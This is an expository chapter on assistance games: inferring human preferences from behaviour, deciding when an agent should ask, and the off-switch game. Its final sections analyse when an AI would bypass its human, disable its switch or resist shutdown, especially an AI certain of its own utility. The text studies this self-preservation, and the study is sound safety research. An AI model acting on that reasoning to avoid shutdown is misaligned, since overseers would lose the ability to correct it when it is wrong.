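Besides performing tasks while R watches, H may push the robot's arm aside, pick one of two plans, give an instruction or press the off-switch. Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat all of these as approximately rational choices. To interpret a choice, R needs to know which options H had and which course of action each option implied for R. R can then put the value of each course of action into the likelihood formula.

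| What H does | Options | Courses of action that R compares |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two plans | The two plans | The plans themselves |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way of doing the task | Those ways of doing it |
| Pushes R's arm | Every push she could have given | R's planned path, bent smoothly to fit each push |
| Presses the off-switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot or carrying on |
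| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she might have given | The actions that fit each instruction |
| Rewards or punishes R | Reward or punishment | What R did and what she had expected it to do |

Suppose that H has not dealt with any other box and presses the off-switch as R reaches for the papers. Stopping R is worth 0 to her, and letting it carry on is worth +10 if the papers are clutter and −20 if they are keepsakes. With β = 7.2, she presses with probability 0.94 if they are keepsakes and 0.20 if they are clutter, so her press lowers the probability of clutter from 0.70 to 0.33. This is slightly stronger evidence than keeping the similar box, because not pressing would lose her 20 if the papers were keepsakes. After this one press, R should also be less likely to throw out similar papers next week.

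The same approach explains why R should not take instructions too literally. Standing still would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water", but Jeon and colleagues conclude that it would be the wrong response, because H could have told R to stand still if she had wanted that. R can also learn from the form of feedback H chooses. If she switches R off when she could have nudged its arm, R can infer that a nudge would not have been enough.

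But R usually has to guess what H's options were. Suppose H kept the similar box only because the bin was full. She had no real choice, so her behaviour is equally likely whether the papers are keepsakes or clutter, and R's estimate should stay at 0.70. If R wrongly assumes that she could have thrown the box out, its estimate falls to 0.37. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and others showing that a mistake about the options can have catastrophic effects on what R infers.

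### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even a perfect record of H's behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole course of action, these additions cancel except for the starting state's term, −Φ(s₀), which H cannot change.

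Other ambiguities are harmless only while the world stays the same. Suppose H takes a bus that is late half the time. The trip might be worth 10 to her if the bus is on time and nothing if it is late, or it might be worth 5 either way. The expected reward is 5 in both cases, so we cannot tell from her decision to take the bus which is true. If the bus company made every bus punctual, the trip would be worth 10 under the first reward function and 5 under the second.

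Skalse and Abate cite a theorem from their earlier work that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by a positive multiple, by potential shaping, or in how they divide the same expected reward among an action's possible results. If H is noisily rational and R knows β and her whole policy, the last two are the only differences R cannot detect, so its estimate ranks every policy correctly, at least in the environment where it watched her.

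H's errors help R infer how strong her preferences are. If she were perfectly rational and kept the similar box, R would learn only that she prefers keeping it. If she keeps such boxes 80% of the time, R can use the formula to infer that the gap in value is β × ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4β. If R does not know β, it cannot tell strong preferences with a lot of noise from weak preferences with little noise.

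R rarely sees a whole policy. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tested an algorithm that infers H's preferences from how she left a room. In one trial, the room had contained two batteries and a toy train that needs a new battery after ten steps. When R arrived, one battery was missing and the train was running. H might want the train to run, or she might dislike batteries and have put one in the train to get rid of it. The algorithm gave some weight to both explanations. R put the remaining battery in the train, which was right in that room. In a room with batteries and no train, the two explanations would call for different behaviour.

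### Many pairs of reward and decision procedure fit too

So far, R has known how H turns her preferences into actions and has been uncertain only about the preferences. Real people procrastinate, forget things and misjudge risks, and R does not know exactly how. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what R could learn if it had to infer H's preferences and her decision procedure at once. They model the decision procedure, including all her biases, as a planner p that maps a reward function to a policy. R knows her policy π and looks for a planner and a reward function that satisfy p(R) = π, where R in the formula is the reward function, not the agent.

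Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces H's policy π, since the planner may ignore the reward function and always produce π. If H keeps her old papers, she might value them and choose well. She might also hate them and reliably choose whatever she likes least, or care about nothing and keep papers out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that R knows what H would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help. Whatever R does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits H's behaviour.

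Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any such program needs only a little extra code to produce the policy π, by applying the planner to the reward function, so the shortest program for a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But a short addition to a program for π is enough to produce an absurd pair, such as a planner that ignores its input and a reward of zero everywhere. Such absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit π.

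Simplicity also fails to distinguish H's true preferences from their exact opposite. If the reward function in the true pair is negated, and the planner negates it again before using it, the new pair produces the same policy and its program is only slightly longer.

The true pair is probably much more complicated than the absurd ones because it would have to describe human biases in detail, though this argument is informal. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of H would need to include how much such things influence her. The proof also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair had the shortest program.

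A poker example is more realistic and harder to dismiss than the case of a woman who always does the opposite of what she wants. H has four tens in the last round of a game against Bob, and she loses only if he holds the two cards that would give him a straight flush. He has been betting confidently and has just raised. She can call, matching his bet so that they compare hands, or fold and give up the money already in the pot. She may want to win money. She may also be attracted to Bob and want him to win, hoping this will put him in a good mood.

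| | H wants to win money | H wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks her hand is better | Calls | Folds |
| She thinks Bob's hand is better | Folds | Calls |

In every cell, H acts sensibly given what she wants and believes. If she calls, R can rule out two of the four combinations, but it still cannot tell whether she wants the money. Her earlier play may not help R tell, because she might have played hard to make Bob's final victory more satisfying. R also cannot rely on asking her, since she may want to hide both her feelings and her poker strategy. If she could also raise, R might learn more from her choice, but it would then have to consider how she expected Bob to respond.

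One reply is that R can make modest assumptions about people. Four tens is a very strong hand, and poker players usually want to win. Suppose R thinks that H wants the money with probability 0.9 and that, whatever she wants, she believes her hand is better with probability 0.95. If she calls, the probability that she wants the money rises to 0.99. For human behaviour in general, R could assume that people mostly do what is good for them and seldom do what is bad for them. This would exclude the reversed preferences and the woman who cares about nothing.

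But ruling out absurd preferences is much easier than finding the right ones. In the poker game, R's conclusion depends mostly on what it assumes about H's beliefs. If R thinks she is equally likely to believe either hand is better, a call leaves its estimate of 0.9 unchanged. With the original assumption, a fold would lower it to 0.32. And if R assumes that people mostly do what is good for them, it will conclude that a smoker who has been trying to quit for years wants to smoke.

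People constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake. Both hope that a few of these assumptions would let R learn the rest from data. Their theorem is consistent with this hope, but it means R cannot get those first assumptions from H's behaviour.

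### When the human model is wrong

In practice, researchers choose a simple human model and accept that it is not quite right. How much harm this does depends on whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* formalises this question. H's behaviour comes from her true reward function through a process g, but R assumes a different process f and settles on a reward function that would produce the same behaviour under f. Then f is robust to g, within a tolerance ε, if f allows every behaviour that g can produce and the reward function R settles on is never further than ε from the true one.

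This requires a measure of distance between reward functions, and comparing the numbers directly would be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers greatly but leaves H's preferences unchanged. Two sets of very small rewards can also be numerically close yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore remove differences that don't affect the ranking of policies before they measure the distance. Their distance runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 exactly when both functions rank all policies in the same order.

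They derive exact conditions for a model to be robust and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. This holds both for small changes in H's policy and for wrong values of parameters such as the discount factor.

If H picks the worse of two options once in 100 choices, the likelihood formula gives a gap in value of 4.6β. If she picks it once in 10,000 choices, the gap is 9.2β. The inferred gap doubles even though her behaviour differs in only about 1% of cases. If some of her errors have nothing to do with value, such as pressing the wrong button, R will badly underestimate how much she minds the worse option.

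A systematic bias can distort inferred preferences more than random mistakes do. Suppose H has nine days to sort a cupboard. Sorting takes 1 unit of effort on the day and brings her a benefit of 10 units the day after, with a tiny penalty for each day's delay. Like many people, she gives too little weight to the future, counting everything after today at half its value. Sorting today seems worth 5 − 1 = 4 to her, and sorting tomorrow seems worth almost 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so she puts it off. She does the same every day until the last, when the only alternative is to give up on the cupboard, so she sorts it.

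If R assumes that H is perfectly rational, it expects her to sort the cupboard on the first day if the result is worth more than 1 to her. After one day's delay, it concludes that the result is worth less than 1, when it is really worth 10. She then sorts the cupboard on the ninth day, which is impossible under R's model. A noisily rational model would have to treat either the delay or the final effort as an error. Researchers have built models that allow for this bias. Skalse and Abate do not expect any human model to be completely accurate, but they cite a 2021 study by Chan and others in which errors in the inferred reward shrank as the human model improved.

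H may also still be learning how to do the task. Giles and Chan give an example with two buttons, one of which usually delivers an apple and the other a banana. If the buttons are so unreliable that each fruit is equally likely from either, an H who knows this has no reason to prefer one button, and R learns nothing from her choice. If she is still finding out what the buttons do, she will tend to press the same one again after getting the fruit she likes and to switch after getting the other, so R can infer her preference from how her choices change.

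R benefits from this only if its model allows for her learning. Giles and Chan simulated a learner on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, so R initially assigned the true one a probability of 4%. When R assumed that her behaviour did not change, that probability had hardly risen after 181 demonstrations. When R's model included learning, it usually worked well even if it was wrong about the details of how she learned. These were simulations with known learning rules, so they do not show how well such models would fit real people.

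### When a demonstration leaves something out

A similar problem arises when H pays attention to only part of a task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and her path sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes farther away. The robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it. Standard methods assume she doesn't care, so the robot later carries coffee right past the laptop.

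In this model, the human H can pay a different amount of attention to each feature of the task, such as distance from the laptop. The probability that she takes a path is proportional to exp(Σ cᵢθᵢφᵢ), where φᵢ measures feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much she cares about it and cᵢ is how much attention she pays to it. Attention and preference appear only as a product, so if cᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well.

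Merker, Walker and Bobu's method looks for features that vary a lot across demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The method then compares each remaining feature's variation with the variation in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator attends to the feature or ignores it. The robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from them, it assumes that the person paid close attention to that feature in the new demonstrations and little attention to it in the old ones.

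In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this method recovered the true reward better than asking about random features did whenever the initial demonstrations had neglected a single feature. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. Before giving new demonstrations, participants received no guidance, watched the robot carry out what it had learned so far, or heard which feature it was uncertain about. The table shows the change in reward after the new demonstrations, as a share of the difference in reward between the worst and best paths.

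| Before the new demonstrations | Change in reward | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 |
| Hearing the uncertain feature | +0.021 | 25.6 |

The last condition differed from the other two by a statistically significant amount in reward, but not in workload. Five participants preferred hearing the feature, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance.

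Much of the improvement came from how the robot used the demonstrations. Without the separate levels of attention, the change after hearing the feature was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied those levels in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. But the robot is justified in assuming that H attended to the laptop only when it has asked her to, because participants who had only watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had got wrong.

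The experiment did not test whether the robot could recognise real indifference. Merker and colleagues told participants at the start that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right feature. They suggest that a future version could first ask H whether she cares about a feature, and ask for demonstrations only if she does.

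## When the agent should ask

A robot takes up H's time when it asks her for new demonstrations, as Merker, Walker and Bobu's did. If R asks too rarely, it may throw out her keepsakes, and if it asks too often, she might as well do the work herself. R can decide when to ask by treating a question as an action and weighing the time it takes her against its expected benefit.

### The rule for asking

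A query q has a set of possible answers and a cost c(q), measured in the same units as reward. R also needs an answer model, P(y | q, θ), which gives the probability of each answer y for each value of θ. The answer model is a human model applied to what H says instead of what she does.

Let b be R's belief about θ, b_y its belief after hearing answer y, and U(a, θ) the utility of action a. Then

V(b) = max over a of Σ_θ b(θ) · U(a, θ)

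VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y | q, b) · V(b_y) − V(b)

V(b) is the value R expects if it acts now, and VoI(q) is the value of information for the question q. R should ask q when VoI(q) is greater than c(q). *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language-model agents and traces the principle to a 1961 textbook by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer.

In the box example, a reliable answer is worth 6, so R should ask if asking reduces the payoff by less than that. If H gives the right answer only nine times out of ten, the answer is worth 4.7.

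What R has already seen changes these figures. Suppose R has watched H deal with a similar box, with β = 7.2 as before:

| What R has seen | Probability of clutter | Best reward without asking | Reward after a reliable answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| H kept a similar box | 0.37 | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| H threw a similar box out | 0.90 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 1.9 |

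If asking reduces utility by 5, R should ask at the start but not after seeing what H did with the other box. Watching H can occasionally make asking more valuable. An answer is worth most, about 6.7, when the probability of clutter is 2/3 and throwing the box out has the same expected value as leaving it. If H's choices are so noisy that seeing her keep a box lowers the probability only to 0.68, the value of asking rises from 6 to 6.4. On average, though, watching H first cannot make a fully reliable answer more valuable.

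Many systems use a simpler rule that doesn't account for the stakes: the agent asks until its confidence passes a fixed threshold. If every utility in the box example were ten times as large, R would be just as confident, but the answer would be worth 60. Dong and colleagues tested the difference with two guessing games. A correct guess earned 1 in the game about animals and 10 in the game about diseases. With the same penalty per question, their agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

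A question is also worth less if H can easily undo a mistake. Suppose she could take the papers back out of the bin and would lose 2 in total instead of 20. Acting at once would then be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, and a reliable answer would add only 0.6.

Under this rule, R looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose R thinks the papers are clutter with probability 0.9, and H's answers are right 80% of the time. If she says they are keepsakes, the probability of clutter falls to 0.69 and R still throws them out, so one answer is worth nothing. If H's errors are independent, two such answers would lower the probability to 0.36 and R would leave the box alone, which makes asking twice worth 0.92.

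### Choosing the question

To calculate the value of information, R must know what it will do with the answer. Researchers have often used information gain instead, which measures how much an answer reduces R's uncertainty about θ, usually in bits. A yes-or-no answer gives one bit if R thought yes and no equally likely and H's reply leaves no doubt about which is correct.

Information gain and the value of information can rank questions differently. R's uncertainty about the papers is 0.88 bits. If R also has no idea whether H prefers blue boxes or green ones, asking about colour would give it 1 bit but would not change what it does with the papers. The colour question has the higher information gain, but its value of information is 0, compared with 6 for the question about the papers. Information gain can still be a sensible measure when R is learning preferences for later tasks that it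 cannot foresee.

Information gain improved on an earlier method, volume removal, which chooses questions expected to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed up to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right, volume removal splits the range in half, and the robot asks whether H prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which she can hardly tell apart. The paper also proves that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under this method, although the robot learns nothing from the answer.

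Information gain avoids this because it equals the difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = H(y | q) − E_θ[H(y | q, θ)]

Here H(·) stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, not for the human. The first term is R's uncertainty about which answer it will hear. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if R knew the human's preferences, which is high when she finds the options hard to tell apart. If the options are identical, both terms are one bit and the gain is zero. If she would certainly choose the first option under half the candidate reward functions and the second under the other half, the gain is one bit. The formula therefore favours questions that H can answer easily, without needing a separate term for difficulty.

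Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and with 12 people and a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order. Each question asked them to choose between two movements. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they were significantly less likely to say they could not tell the options apart when answering those questions, and they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from them. The result depends on how well R's model of the human predicts which choices a person finds easy.

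Bıyık and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for asking from the information gain and proved that R should stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. But the gain is in bits and the penalty is in time or effort, so a designer has to choose how to convert between them. The value of information has the advantage of already being in units of reward. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) used it to decide both what to ask and when. At every step, the agent considers pairs of actions and asks H to compare the pair for which her answer would most improve its next decision, provided the improvement passes a threshold. In a driving simulation with a simulated expert, it scored higthan two other methods and asked fewer questions. The designers still had to choose the threshold, which they set to produce the number of questions they wanted.

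R can also ask about things it has not done. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method in which an agent makes up sequences of behaviour and asks the user to score them before it acts at all. It asks about sequences whose reward it is unsure of, and about others it expects to be very good, very bad or unlike anything it has considered. Asking about those that seem very good can expose a mistake that the agent would otherwise have exploited. In a simple navigation test with simulated users, the agent learned to avoid a trap without ever entering it.

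### What a question tells the human

H also learns from R's questions, and she may learn the wrong thing. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot putting away dishes. It already knows that H wants them stacked, but not how high above the table to carry them. To get the clearest answer about height, it shows her two movements, one that stays low and stacks the dishes and one that stays high and doesn't. She concludes that it hasn't yet learned that she wants them stacked.

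Habibian and colleagues assume that H expects the options in a question to resemble what R would do. If the options match on some feature, she infers that R is sure about it, and if they differ, she infers that R is unsure. Suppose R is certain about stacking the dishes, and its estimate of the best height has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. R could offer two movements that both stack the dishes, one at a height of 0.2 and one at 0.8. These heights have the same mean and standard deviation as R's estimate, so the question would give H an accurate idea of that estimate and its uncertainty.

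A question chosen only to inform H may be useless to R. The two movements H chooses between might both stack the dishes and vary in height along the way, yet have the same average height, so her choice would reveal nothing about the height she prefers. Habibian and colleagues therefore score each question by adding the information R gains to the probability that H assigns to R's actual state of knowledge, with a weight on that probability. As R learns, it has less to gain from each answer, and its questions increasingly serve to show H what it knows.

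In an online survey, 50 people correctly identified what a robot was unsure about from questions designed to reveal it. Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks. They found the questions easier and more revealing when these were chosen both for information gain and to show the robot's uncertainty, rather than for information gain alone. Their ratings of the learned behaviour did not differ significantly, but a study this small could easily miss a difference.

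In a second study, with ten new participants, Habibian and colleagues secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 questions of the combined kind, participants recognised that the robot had learned the other two preferences but not this one. After 12 questions chosen for information gain alone, they were unsure about all three. H needs to know what R has learned to decide whether to let it work unsupervised.

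### Language-model agents that ask

Language models can ask about anything, but they often act on a guess instead. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a simulated household described in text. An agent has to prepare breakfast for one of 16 simulated users, each with about 14 preferences, such as having non-dairy milk or getting drinks before food. Five or six of these usually apply to a given task. The agent can't see the preferences, but it can ask about them, and another language model answers for the user.

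Patel and colleagues also trained an agent to ask, using a method they call Reflection-DPO. A teacher model that knows the preferences chooses an action, and the student model suggests a question that might have helped it choose the same one. If an answer would make the student sufficiently more likely to choose the teacher's action, the student learns to ask the question. Otherwise, it usually learns to take the teacher's action. This test resembles the value of information, except that it measures agreement with the teacher instead of reward and doesn't penalize asking.

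The trained agent satisfied 42.9% of the preferences of users not included in its training, 8.6 percentage points more than the untrained model. It also asked about four times as many questions as the untrained model. An agent that asked before every action satisfied even more preferences, but it asked more than 22 questions per breakfast.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, ran the same test on an agent called REVOIR, which treats the conversation as an assistance game. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and weighs them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates her answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its plan. REVOIR asks only if the best question has a higher net value than acting. REVOIR needs no additional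 training. The table gives the results for new users, all with Llama 3.1 70B as the underlying model.

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, given other users' preferences as examples | 56.0% | about 2 |
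| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR asked about as many questions as the untrained model and satisfied far more preferences, so the number of questions cannot explain the difference. Its questions may have been better, but it also compares several plans before choosing one and asks all its questions before starting work, while the other agents mix asking and acting. Even the agent that knew the preferences satisfied only about two thirds of them, because it sometimes left out steps, such as buttering the toast.

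Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also gave agents ambiguous factual questions. In one version, the agent's first answer was final, and in the other, the simulated user could correct it. With a smaller Llama model, REVOIR asked less when corrections were possible, and its questions and the user's corrections together numbered fewer than its questions in the first version. The other methods asked more. Letting a model reason for longer before replying did not help it decide when to ask. Above a low level of reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, asked very few questions.

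The rule works only as well as the estimates that go into it. Dong and colleagues compared their agent with others that asked a fixed number of questions or used a confidence threshold. It matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the others for each task and cost. But in a series of guessing games with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it did worse than the best alternative at the two highest costs:

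| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asks nothing) |

If its probabilities are correct, an agent that follows the rule should on average do at least as well as one that asks nothing. The loss at a cost of 0.20 therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the model's stated probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

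Most of these experiments used simulated users, but *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) reports a study with 30 people. Its agent, CLIPR, asks a few questions at the start, records the answers as rules such as "Always serve drinks cold", and considers asking again only when its choices become unusually inaccurate. It rejects any new rule that would have made its past choices less accurate.

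After asking up to five opening questions, CLIPR chose what the participant preferred in 84.0% of familiar kitchen situations, compared with 69.5% for an agent that worked from the raw conversation and 61.4% for one that learned from continual corrections. In unfamiliar situations, the figures were 87.3%, 85.3% and 80.5%, and CLIPR's lead over the raw-conversation agent was not statistically significant. Participants also found CLIPR less effort to use. However, CLIPR has to find out whether each of its choices was right, and if H has to tell it, that takes up her time too.

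### Answers that bind the agent

In all of these calculations, H's answer only informs R. R updates its belief and then does whatever looks best to it, even if H would have decided differently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that a free question cannot leave R worse off on average, assuming that the answer changes R's beliefs but not the actions available to it.

Suppose R instead asks, "May I throw this box out, or should I switch myself off?" and abides by the answer. If H tells it to switch off, R can no longer throw the box out, whatever it now believes about the papers. The off-switch game consists of a single request of this kind.

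Let a_y be the action to which answer y commits R. The expected rewards after the two kinds of question, before subtracting any cost, are

informing: Σ_y P(y) · max over a of E[U(a) | y]

binding: Σ_y P(y) · E[U(a_y) | y]

R never expects a binding answer to be worth more than an informing one with the same content, because R could choose a_y itself after an informing answer. The two are worth the same if R would have followed the answer anyway. In the box example with a reliable H, both are worth 7, because R would leave the papers alone once it learned they were keepsakes.

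The difference appears when R trusts its own judgement more than hers. In the earlier case, R gives clutter a probability of 0.9 and H is right 80% of the time. Acting at once is worth 7. Asking what the papers are is also worth 7, since R would throw them out whatever she said. Asking permission is worth 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 6.8, so R would rather not ask permission, even if asking carried no penalty.

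But R may be overconfident. If the true probability of clutter is 0.7, acting at once is worth 1 on average, while asking permission is worth 4.4. An informing answer would not help H, because R would still throw the papers out. A binding answer protects her from errors in R's beliefs, although by R's calculation it makes things slightly worse.

The answer to a request for permission is binding only if R must abide by it whether or not R agrees, or if something outside R stops it from acting without consent. If R obeys a refusal only when it agrees, the refusal is just more evidence. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) models consent as a record of what an agent may do, kept separate from the agent's beliefs. Only a verified act of consent or revocation can change that record.

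If R needs H's permission to act, it may have a reason to ask even when it has nothing to learn. For example, if R is certain that the papers are clutter but isn't allowed to throw them out without H's permission, that permission is worth 10 to R.

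## The off-switch game: why uncertainty can make shutdown acceptable

The off-switch game reduces an assistance game to a single request for permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made it as simple as they could, and they compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model of many situations that are more complicated. Because the game has so few moves, we can calculate exactly when R is better off leaving its off-switch alone.

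### The three options

R has one action in mind, such as throwing out the box of papers. The action is worth U to H. She knows U, but R has only a probability distribution over it. R moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once. This covers every way of bypassing H, including disabling the switch.
- It can switch itself off.
- It can wait, which means telling H what it plans to do and letting her decide. She then either switches R off or lets it go ahead.

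Both players receive the same payoff:

| R's choice | If H would switch R off | If H would let R go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | U |

Giving shutdown a value of 0 only sets the zero point of the scale, so U is how much better or worse the action is for H than having R switched off.

Let π(U) be the probability that H lets R go ahead when the action is worth U. A rational H always lets R go ahead if U is zero or more and always stops it if U is negative. The advantage of waiting over R's best alternative is

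Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E is an average over R's belief about U. R should wait if Δ is positive and bypass H or switch itself off if Δ is negative.

This depends on H's decision being related to U, not on how often she stops R. Suppose R treated her like lightning, which might cut the power whatever R was doing. If R goes ahead with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth p·E[U]. That value lies between 0 and E[U], so waiting can't be better than both switching off and acting immediately. R can at best be indifferent to its switch, as in the design by Soares and colleagues.

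### Why R waits for a rational human

To prove that Δ is never negative when H is rational, we can compare waiting with each alternative separately.

If R waits instead of acting at once, the outcome changes only when H switches it off. The payoff is then 0 instead of U, so the average gain is E[(1 − π(U))·(−U)].

If R waits instead of switching itself off, the outcome changes only when H lets it go ahead. The payoff is then U instead of 0, so the average gain is E[π(U)·U].

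Δ measures waiting against whichever alternative is better, so it equals the smaller of these gains:

Δ = min{E[(1 − π(U))·(−U)], E[π(U)·U]}

A rational H stops R when U is negative and otherwise lets it go ahead. The gain from waiting rather than acting at once is therefore the average harm she prevents, P(U < 0)·E[−U | U < 0]. The gain from waiting rather than switching off is the average benefit she lets through, P(U > 0)·E[U | U > 0]. Neither gain can be negative, so neither can Δ. If R thinks the action could be good or bad, both gains are positive, and waiting is strictly better than acting at once or switching off.

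In the box example, H prevents an average harm of 0.3 × 20 = 6 and allows an average benefit of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Δ is the smaller of these, 6, the same as the value of a reliable answer when R could ask her about the papers.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Russell's in which R, an assistant, could book H into an expensive hotel. R thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If R proposes the hotel and waits, she agrees with probability 0.6, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

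R can prefer to wait even when it is fairly confident. Suppose it thinks the booking is worth anywhere between −10 and 90, which makes it 90% confident that she wants the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40, while waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so R still prefers to wait, but only by 0.5. The game subtracts nothing for waiting. If it counted H's time, and the question took up more than 0.5 worth of it, R would book the hotel without asking.

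An R that expects to do harm also has a reason to wait. If it thinks the booking is worth between −60 and 40, booking at once is worth −10 and switching itself off is worth 0. Proposing the hotel is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, because there is a 0.4 chance that H likes it and accepts, and its average value in that case is 20. If H is rational, R never gains by shutting itself down before she can decide.

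Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning exactly analogous to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never has negative expected value. R can infer the sign of U from a rational H's decision, so R would follow that decision even if it were not binding. The theorem about waiting also depends on Good's assumptions. As Neth points out, R must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and the information must be free.

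The proof also requires H to know U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that when R and H each know things the other does not, R may avoid shutdown even if H is perfectly rational.

### An agent that is certain of her preferences

Suppose now that R is certain of U. The averages disappear from the formula, which leaves

Δ = min{−U(1 − π(U)), U·π(U)}

If U is positive, the smaller term is −U(1 − π(U)), since it is zero or less and U·π(U) is zero or more. This is the value H loses by stopping a good action. If U is negative, the smaller term is U·π(U), the harm she does by allowing a bad action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper swaps these two cases, apparently by mistake, since Δ could then never be negative however badly H chose.

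So if R is certain, Δ is at most zero, and it is zero only if H never makes the wrong decision. Suppose R is certain that the papers are clutter and that H will press the switch by mistake once in 100 times. Waiting is worth 9.9 and throwing the papers out at once is worth 10, so R bypasses her to gain 0.1. The gain is tiny, but R expects no benefit from her oversight that would offset it. Even if H never makes a mistake, R is merely indifferent and has no positive reason to keep the switch working.

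An R like this will also resist when H has good reason to press the off switch. If the papers are keepsakes, she will try to stop R, but R has already ruled out that explanation and can only treat her decision as a mistake.

R can know H's preferences and still be uncertain about U. For example, R may know exactly how much H values keepsakes and how little she values clutter, but not know which the box contains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this in reply to the suggestion that a machine with the right utility function would need no off-switch. If H knows a crucial fact that R lacks, R may choose an action that H can see is disastrous.

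In an interview on a podcast about risks from AI (Filan, 2021), Hadfield-Menell accepted that an agent arguably needs no off-switch once its uncertainty is gone, provided its inference was set up correctly. But when R is certain, it makes the same calculation whether it is right or wrong, and H needs the switch in case R is wrong.

### A human who makes mistakes

No real H is perfectly rational, so it matters how many mistakes R should put up with. Suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever is in the box. With probability 0.7 the papers are clutter, and she lets R throw them out unless she errs. With probability 0.3 they are keepsakes, and she stops R unless she errs. Waiting is then worth

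0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

Acting at once is worth 1, so waiting is best when 7 − 13e is greater than 1. This is true if e is less than 6/13, or about 46%.

R should therefore defer to an H who does only slightly better than a coin toss. This is less strange than it sounds, because R's own judgement is poor here. It would be right to throw the papers out 70% of the time, but a mistake costs twice as much as a success brings in. The more confident R is, the more reliable H has to be:

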